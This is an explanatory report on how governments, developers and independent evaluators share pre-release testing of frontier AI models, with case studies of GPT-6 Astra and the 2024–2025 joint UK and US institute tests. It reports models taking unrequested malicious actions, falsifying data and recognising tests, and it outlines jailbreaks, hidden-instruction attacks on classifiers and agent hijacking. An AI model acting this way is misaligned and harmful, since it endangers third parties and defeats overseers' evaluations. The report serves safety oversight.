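# Why governments and AI companies share responsibility for testing frontier models, and where that division of labour breaks down

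## What a frontier model is tested for, and who does the testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers, the companies that train these models and decide on their release, do most of the testing for dangerous abilities and weak protections. Since the end of 2023, government bodies, first in Britain and then in the United States, have also tested some of these models, usually by agreement with the developer. A handful of independent organisations test them too.

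Most of this work concerns a few kinds of severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' published policies. The most common concerns are that a model could help someone make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protections.

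### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, illustrates how frontier models are tested. The main record is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.

A model that can run code and use tools can do damage before any customer sees it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that versions of its Claude models had breached three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. OpenAI put automated monitors on every use of Astra in which the model acted through tools, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, and alert staff who can interrupt the run.

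The next stage was internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company. OpenAI made some of its alignment tests, which measure how closely a model keeps to what its developer and users intend, "blocking" at this stage. Employees could not use Astra widely as a coding agent until those tests and a period of restricted use were over. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had done a similar alignment assessment before deploying its Claude Mythos Preview model internally.

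Most of the card covers pre-deployment testing, which is done before customers or the public get the model. OpenAI's staff tested Astra in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They concluded that it had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest on the company's scale and a first for any of its models. Outside groups also tested versions of Astra before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, looked at alignment, and the evaluator Apollo Research had three days to look at deception. The security company Irregular tested hacking, and the non-profit SecureBio tested biology.

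Post-deployment testing covers everything after release. OpenAI extended its monitors to customers' use of Astra with tools, and on September 28 the AI Security Institute published its own account of the model's behaviour in simulated cyberattacks. If a developer has no agreement with a government, official testers may be able to test its model only at this stage. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it for download in June 2026, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name.

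### Capability evaluation and safeguard testing

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In one example from the Astra card, OpenAI gave the model 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, the level at which its rules would require extra protections.

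In safeguard testing, testers check whether someone can get dangerous help from a model despite its protections. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how a certain detective novel ends. When the model refuses a direct request, the tester asks for the last chapter as a stage play or in Latin, or asks ten innocent-looking questions about where each character was standing. Any trick that works is called a jailbreak, and the developer can try to block it.

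UK AISI measures a model's safeguards partly by how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried.

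The number of attempts matters as much as the time. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no dangerous help in any of them. If each attempt worked independently with probability *p*, at least one would work with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A safeguard that fails on 1% of attempts would then have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often.

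Capability evaluation and safeguard testing call for different versions of the same model, because a model that refuses a question can appear not to know the answer. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, well under OpenAI's mark of 80%. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. For this reason, developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). Anthropic has released one model in two forms that have the same underlying abilities but pose different risks to the public. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has those safeguards lifted.

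Alignment tests separately examine what a model does without being asked. UK AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

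### What a result can and cannot show

A failed attempt does not prove that an ability is absent. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or a longer run might draw out more. When Irregular tested Astra, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (software with all its defences in place). OpenAI's own experts ran the model at its highest effort with up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into a widely used browser. The first success took 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some defences, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12. A test with a one-day limit would have recorded no working attack. OpenAI has withheld the products' names, so outsiders cannot tell how far the two sets of targets differed.

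Limited access makes such misses more likely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically have days rather than weeks to test a model, and often get "black-box" access, meaning they can send queries and read the replies but cannot look at the model's internal workings.

Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws during training inflated the result. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to get in. OpenAI built a new test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, which gives better evidence of how the model handles flaws it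 hasn't seen.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research put Astra through a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples across Apollo's tests contained some written sign that the model thought it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In UK AISI's tests, Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so its attacks there might overstate what it would do to real targets.

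As a partial check, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. Astra had 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. Stated recognition of tests therefore does not seem to explain the improvement on this measure, but the check cannot detect recognition that never appears in the text.

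Results also go out of date, because each one holds for a single version of a model, with the tools and safeguards it had when it was tested. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and SecureBio tested earlier versions that were not identical to the product. On September 29, less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's card. Testing a model that acts all day with a person's accounts is different from testing one that answers when asked, even if the underlying model has not changed.

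### The testers

**Developers' own teams** have the fullest access to a model, but they can stop its release only if the company's leadership backs them. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, but each company wrote its own policy.

**CAISI** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It focuses on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It cannot demand access, so companies take part "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It also cannot stop a release, although other arms of the US government have found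 ways to restrict one.

**UK AISI**, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It too depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026). The following month a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026). The institute has no power over releases, and its founding paper, the department's *Introducing the AI Safety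 Institute* (2023), said it would not be responsible for release decisions or try to designate any system as "safe".

**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It differs from the other bodies because the Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and, in serious cases, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. However, no model needs the Office's approval before release.

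**Third-party evaluators** work outside both government and the companies that develop the models. METR, a non-profit, tests models and reviews developers' safety claims, while Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio each have a narrower speciality. None of them can demand access or stop a release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it does not define what "appropriate" means in practice.

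### Four separate roles

The phrase "passed its safety tests" conflates four jobs that different people can hold: running the tests, setting the pass mark, deciding whether to release the model, and answering for that decision.

With Astra, only the first job was widely shared. OpenAI set the thresholds for its own scale, sometimes with little evidence to go on. For one biology test it chose 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that any threshold for the task was difficult to set. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, so a somewhat different threshold would not have changed the result, but it would have mattered if the scores had been closer to 0.75. OpenAI's leadership also decided whether to release the model, using advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and a safeguards report that is public only in summary.

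Answering for a decision means explaining it to someone entitled to ask, and facing a consequence if the explanation is poor. A system card provides part of the explanation. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but developers still set the thresholds in the framework. Government testing does not provide the missing accountability. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of the British Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given UK AISI their newest models before release, the minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested. A legislator who wants to know whether UK AISI tested a particular model depends largely on what the institute and the developer choose to publish.

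## Why neither developers nor governments can do the testing alone

When companies and governments share the testing of frontier models, it becomes harder to say who answers for the result. Putting one body in charge would be simpler. The argument against doing so starts from what each side has and the other lacks:

1. Some flaws in a frontier model could badly harm people who neither built the model nor bought it, and testing before release can find some of those flaws.
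2. Finding and repairing a flaw takes the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), a record of the training, and engineers who know the model well. The developer has all of these.
3. Judging how much a flaw matters takes knowledge of who might exploit it and how. Governments hold some of that knowledge in classified form.
4. A credible judgement needs a judge who does not profit from the release. The developer does profit, while a government has no sales to protect and owes a duty to the public.
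5. Holding back a model against its developer's wishes takes legal authority, which only a state has.
6. Neither side can easily get what the other has.

If these points hold, no single body can find a serious flaw, judge it fairly and make sure that someone repairs it.

Fewer tests depend on classified knowledge than one might expect. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, because a tester can learn a lot from how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods. A government may also see AI as a strategic technology and want to stay ahead of its rivals, as Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*. Such a government might be lenient with a model from a domestic company.

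Both sides can also acquire some of what they lack, since governments can hire engineers and companies can hire people with clearances. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that a government body needs if developers are to send it sensitive information: the ability to keep it secret, the expertise to understand it, the resources and legal power to respond, and independence. The paper adds that governments will need time and talent to develop these. Even so, hiring would not give governments the model weights or remove companies' commercial interest in their own models.

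### What developers can keep from governments

A developer chooses which of its test results outsiders see. It can report only its best runs, or only how a model behaves with its safeguards switched on, which hides what the model could do for someone who got past them. Outside evaluators sometimes have to settle for the developer's assurance. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such an attestation is useful, but it does not let an evaluator check the underlying results.

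Models used only inside a company are even harder for outsiders to assess. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors examine a released model whether or not the developer wants them to, but an internal model receives no such scrutiny, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The internal version may also be riskier. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to change code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee these systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

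Most of what the public knows about how AI companies use their own models internally comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development and reported a fourfold average gain in productivity. Outsiders would have had little chance of learning this otherwise.

Incidents can go unreported in the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that Kolt and colleagues describe, had more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but it covers tangible harms from models already in use, not near misses. If an engineer inside a company stops a model from doing something dangerous, a government may never hear of it.

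Developers have some good reasons to withhold information about their internal deployments. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept that figures on computing power can reveal a company's strategy, and that details of its safeguards can help attackers. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also push its rivals to speed up. Developers also have worse reasons, such as wanting to avoid scrutiny of models that work with little human supervision. The paper proposes that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

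There is some evidence that outside testers find vulnerabilities when companies give them access. David Rein, a member of METR's staff, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new ones. One exercise at one company cannot show how common such vulnerabilities are, but these matter because the system is meant to catch other failures.

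A developer can also choose not to test for dangerous properties, in which case a duty to report them is little help. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

### What governments can keep from developers

Governments hold secret threat intelligence that can be relevant to testing. For example, a test of whether a model could help build an advanced biological weapon might draw on classified data about engineered pathogens. Some company employees can get clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale classified work is difficult in the private sector, and impossible in some areas for the most sensitive material. Officials may therefore be unable to tell a developer why a particular answer from its model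 worries them.

Governments can also withhold the test questions and the pass mark. Keeping the questions secret makes technical sense, because leaked questions can end up in training data and inflate later scores. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to protect official test sets. But a developer that does not know the pass mark cannot tell how close its model is to failing, or design safeguards to meet the standard.

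Finally, a government can withhold the reasons for its decisions. If it orders a company to withdraw a model, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company can fix only the faults that officials describe. Outsiders may learn even less, as a British MP found when asking about UK AISI's testing.

A developer can keep almost anything about its model secret, while a government's special knowledge is mostly about weapons, hostile states and serious crime. Secrecy by a developer makes the release of an unsafe model more likely, whereas secrecy by a government can keep a safe model off the market or leave engineers working on the wrong problem.

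### Three levels of access

More access would reduce the developer's advantage, but access can mean many things. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each adding to the one before, to give the EU's call for "appropriate" access a definite meaning.

| Level | What a tester can do with the model | What the developer explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send queries; read the replies and the chain of thought; try earlier versions and versions without refusals; switch filters off | The model's standing instructions and tools; broad topics in the training data; the safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 working days |
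| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on the tester's own data; change how it selects words; read the probability it gives to each word; see how the filters respond | More detail on tools and settings; how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter the model's internal activity; train it towards any goal the tester chooses; test the filters separately | The make-up of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; the points at which filters step in | More than 20 working days |

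In the earlier example, a model must never reveal how a certain detective novel ends. At AL1, a tester sees what the model writes. The tester can find out whether the ordinary version is withholding the ending or lacks the information by asking a version without refusals.

At AL2, the tester can also see the probabilities of words the model didn't write. Suppose the model names the murderer in one reply out of 10,000. A tester who sends 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of never seeing the name, but reading the probabilities would let them measure that small chance directly. Training the model further on a few dozen other plot summaries might also show how easily it can be made to reveal the name.

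At AL3, the tester can look for the murderer's name in the model's internal activity, even if it never appears in a reply. This matters most for hidden behaviour such as a "backdoor", which appears only in response to a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger could send queries for months without finding the backdoor. Charnock and colleagues think such flaws would be very hard to find through queries alone, even for a tester who had the full training data.

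The proposal matches the level of access to the stakes. AL1 might be enough for a small update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 for a release that depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 to be "clearly within reach", since companies had already offered parts of it at various times. As far as they could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. The access outside evaluators actually got often fell short of even AL1. For example, they had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

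Giving testers deeper access creates security risks and more work for the company. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and access to its internal activity might help someone reconstruct part of the model. A company can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers or having testers work on site, but its staff must then set up and supervise the work. A long test can also delay a release, or produce results for a version that the company has since changed.

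The levels are a first attempt, and Charnock and colleagues had only public information about what companies provide. The levels also cover only disclosure from developers to testers, so even AL3 does not require a government tester to tell the developer what it knows about a threat.

### Who gains from a test

Access does not determine who should pay for a test or whether a developer would choose to run it. The following example and all its figures are invented.

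A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cause $5 billion of harm if nobody found it. The expected harm is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. A test would catch the flaw 80% of the time, and the developer could then fix it, so the test is worth $80 million to society. The test costs $30 million, including the cost of delay, so its net benefit to society is $50 million.

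Suppose the developer would bear 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. The test would then be worth $8 million to the developer but still cost $30 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

In general, let *p* be the chance of the flaw, *H* the harm, *d* the chance that the test catches it, *C* the cost of the test and *s* the developer's share of the harm. Society gains from the test when *pdH* exceeds *C*. The developer gains only when *s* × *pdH* exceeds *C*, which means its share of the harm must be more than *C* ÷ *pdH*. In this example, that threshold is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

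Competition makes matters worse, because delay costs a developer more when a rival is about to launch a similar model. If the total cost of the test rises to $60 million, the test pays for the developer only if it bears at least 75% of the harm. Society would still gain at least $20 million, and probably more, because some of the sales that the developer loses go to its rival and are no loss to society. A rule that made every competitor run the same test would remove much of this extra cost. Stricter liability would also help by raising the developer's share of the harm, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

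Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and it is a standard reason for government intervention. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) rely on this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential case for regulating these models.

A test's value also depends on the tester's access to the model. By the same arithmetic, if poor access cut the catch rate from 80% to 30%, the test would be worth $30 million, exactly what it costs. A second test can add much less than the first. Suppose the developer has already run its test, and a government test would catch half of the flaws it missed. The government test would be worth another $10 million, or close to nothing if it only repeated the developer's questions. A government test is therefore worth its cost only if it brings knowledge, methods or independence that the developer's test lacked.

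Nobody knows the real value of *p*, the chance of the flaw. If it were 0.5% instead of 2%, the test would be worth $20 million to society, less than it would cost to run. Much of the disagreement about compulsory testing is about this number. Companies also don't behave exactly like the one in the example. They already pay for many tests that no law requires, perhaps because they value their reputations or because their staff care about the result. The example shows only that a developer can have a financial reason to skip a test that is clearly worth running.

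### Leaving the testing to developers

The case for leaving testing to developers is that they know how to do it. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to the US government's "dearth of technical expertise" and expect the public to keep relying on large developers for knowledge of these models for the foreseeable future, even if strict regulation passes and independent testing expands. Officials have missed important developments before. Kolt and colleagues recall that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models of this kind. Weak regulators can also do harm. Anderljung and colleagues warn that early rules may lock in poor practices, and that officials who understand less than the companies they oversee may end up serving those companies' interests.

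Governments can hire skilled staff, however. Stein and colleagues counted the staff who do comparable work at US agencies and found about 1,800 in aviation and 1,200 in medical devices. Scaling those numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024 gave them 600 to 900 staff based on aviation and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. These estimates are rough, and the industry has grown since. But a large state could hire that many people, and UK AISI's technical team is already as large as the lowest estimate. The institute calls model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science", which suggests that developers' methods are not settled either.

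The company in the invented example declines to test because the test would not be profitable, and more skilled engineers would not change that incentive. Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. Stein and colleagues give the example of oil companies, which did not always share their research on climate change.

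Ball and Ramakrishnan are still right that governments will need developers' knowledge. That is a reason to make developers run tests and hand over the results, but it doesn't settle who should judge the results.

### State approval of every release

At the other extreme, a government could require its approval before any frontier model goes on sale. This would deal with the incentive problem directly, because a developer could not save money by skipping the test. It would also give the final decision to officials who, at least in a democracy, answer to voters.

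Mark and Scher describe how approval might work, using three American regulators as models. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a medicine from laboratory research through human trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission first to build a reactor and then to run it. They add that governments usually act only after a disaster. The FAA, for instance, was created in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI system might leave no chance to learn from the first disaster.

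Other proposals are more gradual. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a "release gate" that would grow out of existing requirements to share test results. Independent bodies would test a model, and regulators could then allow its release, demand further tests or require better safeguards. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) urges governments to consider approval seriously, but wants them to do much preparatory work before they apply it to frontier models.

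Mark and Scher themselves raise the objection that official procedure may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law before any US agency could run such a system.

The comparison with medicines is also flawed. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a pill does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas an AI model can. The developer may give it new tools, as OpenAI did with Astra's always-on agents, or weaken a filter, and users may find a new jailbreak. Ball and Ramakrishnan think banks are a better comparison, because a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Regulators therefore watch the bank continuously as well as approving what it sells. The comparison with aircraft has a similar weakness. The FAA can approve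 one design and check that each new aircraft matches it, but a frontier model has no fixed design of that kind, and people use it for purposes that nobody listed in advance.

Approval at release would also come too late for some risks. Thieves could steal a model before its launch, and employees may already have used it for months. Anderljung and colleagues suggest the most dangerous models might need a licence for development as well. They note that in the United States even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may fly it. They would reserve licensing for the activities with the highest risk, and warn that it could strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily handle the paperwork.

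Developers would still need to test their models under a strict approval system. Drug companies run most of the trials of their medicines and must submit detailed plans and results to the FDA, which judges them. An FDA for AI would also divide the work, but with more power for the state. Its decisions would be only as good as the information developers gave it, and people could challenge them only to the extent that the government was willing to explain them.

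### Private auditors instead of both

If companies have a conflict of interest and governments are slow, independent firms might seem the natural choice to test models. They can specialise, hire quickly and pay market salaries, and competition between them might improve the tests. Having several evaluators with different funders would also protect testing from cuts to a government institute's budget, a risk that Thurnherr and colleagues take seriously.

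Private auditing works this way elsewhere. Stein and colleagues compared nine inspection systems, most of them in the United States. Private auditors check the security of radio devices, and the public authority mainly checks the auditors. There are too many devices for officials to test each one, the possible harm is fairly low and the tests are well understood. The auditing of company accounts follows a similar pattern.

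Few companies make frontier models, the possible harm is severe but uncertain, and much of the testing involves sensitive information. In the industries Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies did more of the auditing themselves under these conditions, as in aviation and in cybersecurity for nuclear plants. But the study recorded who does the auditing and did not measure how well it works, so it cannot show that public inspectors are better at the job. Its nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of risk from those of history and politics.

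The more basic difficulty is that auditors who depend on repeat business from the companies they test have a reason to please them. Governments could weaken that incentive by appointing or paying the auditors, but the state would then be involved again. Private auditors can do much of the testing, but they need the state to make developers grant access, cooperate and act on bad results. Most also cannot use the most sensitive classified material.

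### Dividing the work test by test

Since none of the three can do the whole job, Thurnherr and colleagues assign the design of each test according to what it requires. They first ask who can design it, which depends on expertise, security clearances, access to the model and money. Among those who can, they ask who would be quickest and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If the best-qualified designer has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body could tell if the test did not work.

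The answers differ even within biology. They would have government institutes design a test that uses deep access to a model, and possibly classified data, to find out whether it can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. They would have governments fund several outside groups to study how much a model helps people who have only unclassified information, and perhaps oblige companies to develop tests that officials can check. They would do the same for black-box tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, because there is plenty of expertise outside government and most of the information is not secret.

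Stein and colleagues, who study the whole auditing process, propose a similar division. They would involve public bodies directly in the most sensitive tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could run standard benchmarks and most checks on a company's management and security, and officials would oversee the firms' work.

In practice these roles will overlap. Someone who runs a test may be unable to interpret a surprising score without knowing how the test was built, and a test meant to draw out the abilities of one particular model may require as much access to that model to design as to run. A government institute that designs a test in secret may therefore have to run it as well, and will still need the developer's engineers to explain what the model did.

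## Government testers working inside companies' release process, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, some developers have let government staff test their models and safeguards before release, and have fixed flaws the testers found. No law required this cooperation. It is the best-documented example of the two sides sharing the work successfully, though most of the documents come from the companies and agencies that took part.

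### The first agreements and joint tests

On August 29, 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave CAISI a way to access that company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

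UK AISI had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. A critic inferred in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the testers had only the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal.

The first joint test covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. The two institutes examined biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, in the same areas except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and gave the developer its initial findings before release. For comparison, they ran the same tasks on older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and the original Sonnet. The comparison for o1 also included the upgraded Sonnet.

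In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. It received a task and some software tools, proposed a command, saw the result and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of steps. In CAISI's cybersecurity test of o1, the model had ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. CAISI counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Test | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
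|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| CAISI: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The uncertain entry reflects a conflict between two official documents: NIST's summary gives o1 36% on the apprentice tasks, while the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%. (US AISI was CAISI's abbreviation at the time.)

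Small differences in the table mean little. On the hacking challenges, the new Sonnet scored 32.5% and its best rival scored 35%, a difference of one challenge. A score of 45% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, by the formula the institutes used. The clearest sign of progress was that o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did.

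On average, o1 solved 35% of the challenges in a single attempt and 45% when given ten attempts. If it had a 35% chance of solving each challenge on every attempt, it would have solved nearly 99% of them in ten. More attempts in the same set-up would therefore probably not have solved most of the remaining challenges.

In biology, CAISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Both models mostly scored below human experts, but did better when CAISI gave them software for analysing DNA and proteins. With those tools, the new Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI published no biology findings for either model.

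CAISI also drew on experts from other parts of the US government, a group that a developer could not easily assemble itself. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed o1's hacking attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks on the new Sonnet and got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI, which also used private methods, could routinely get past them. Both institutes considered this consistent with earlier research on other models. NIST's summary does not describe any changes Anthropic made in response before release.

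In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a system was safe or appropriate to release. They expected users to find better ways to use the model, and more ways past its safeguards, than they had found in their limited testing period. The tests of o1 had greater problems, partly because the early version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. UK AISI could not estimate the limit of o1's hacking ability in the time it had, and its automated tasks included only two at expert level and none at the level of a state attacker.

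### Attacking the safeguards in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI let US CAISI and UK AISI attack safeguards that were still under development. Both companies published accounts on September 12, Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Anthropic's work with the institutes centred on its "Constitutional Classifiers", a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of it on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them prototypes, models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and its detailed rules on prohibited content. It also let them see the classifiers' scores during testing, so they could tell whether a refused attack had nearly succeeded. Charnock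 and colleagues later classed this as "grey-box" access.

The testers found that they could mislead the classifiers with hidden instructions and disguise harmful requests or answers so that the classifiers did not recognise them. They also built automated systems that turned weak attacks into stronger ones, and one of these systems produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched the hidden-instruction weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised content. In response to a different universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that attack.

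OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access to the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and in GPT-5. UK AISI received unreleased safeguards, versions of the models without certain protections, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual defences so that testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again.

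UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Several of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material enter or leave without the monitoring system checking it. Tests of the model alone could have missed these flaws, because they depended on how the product's parts worked together.

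CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. It had early access to the product and later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the released version. Its team first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

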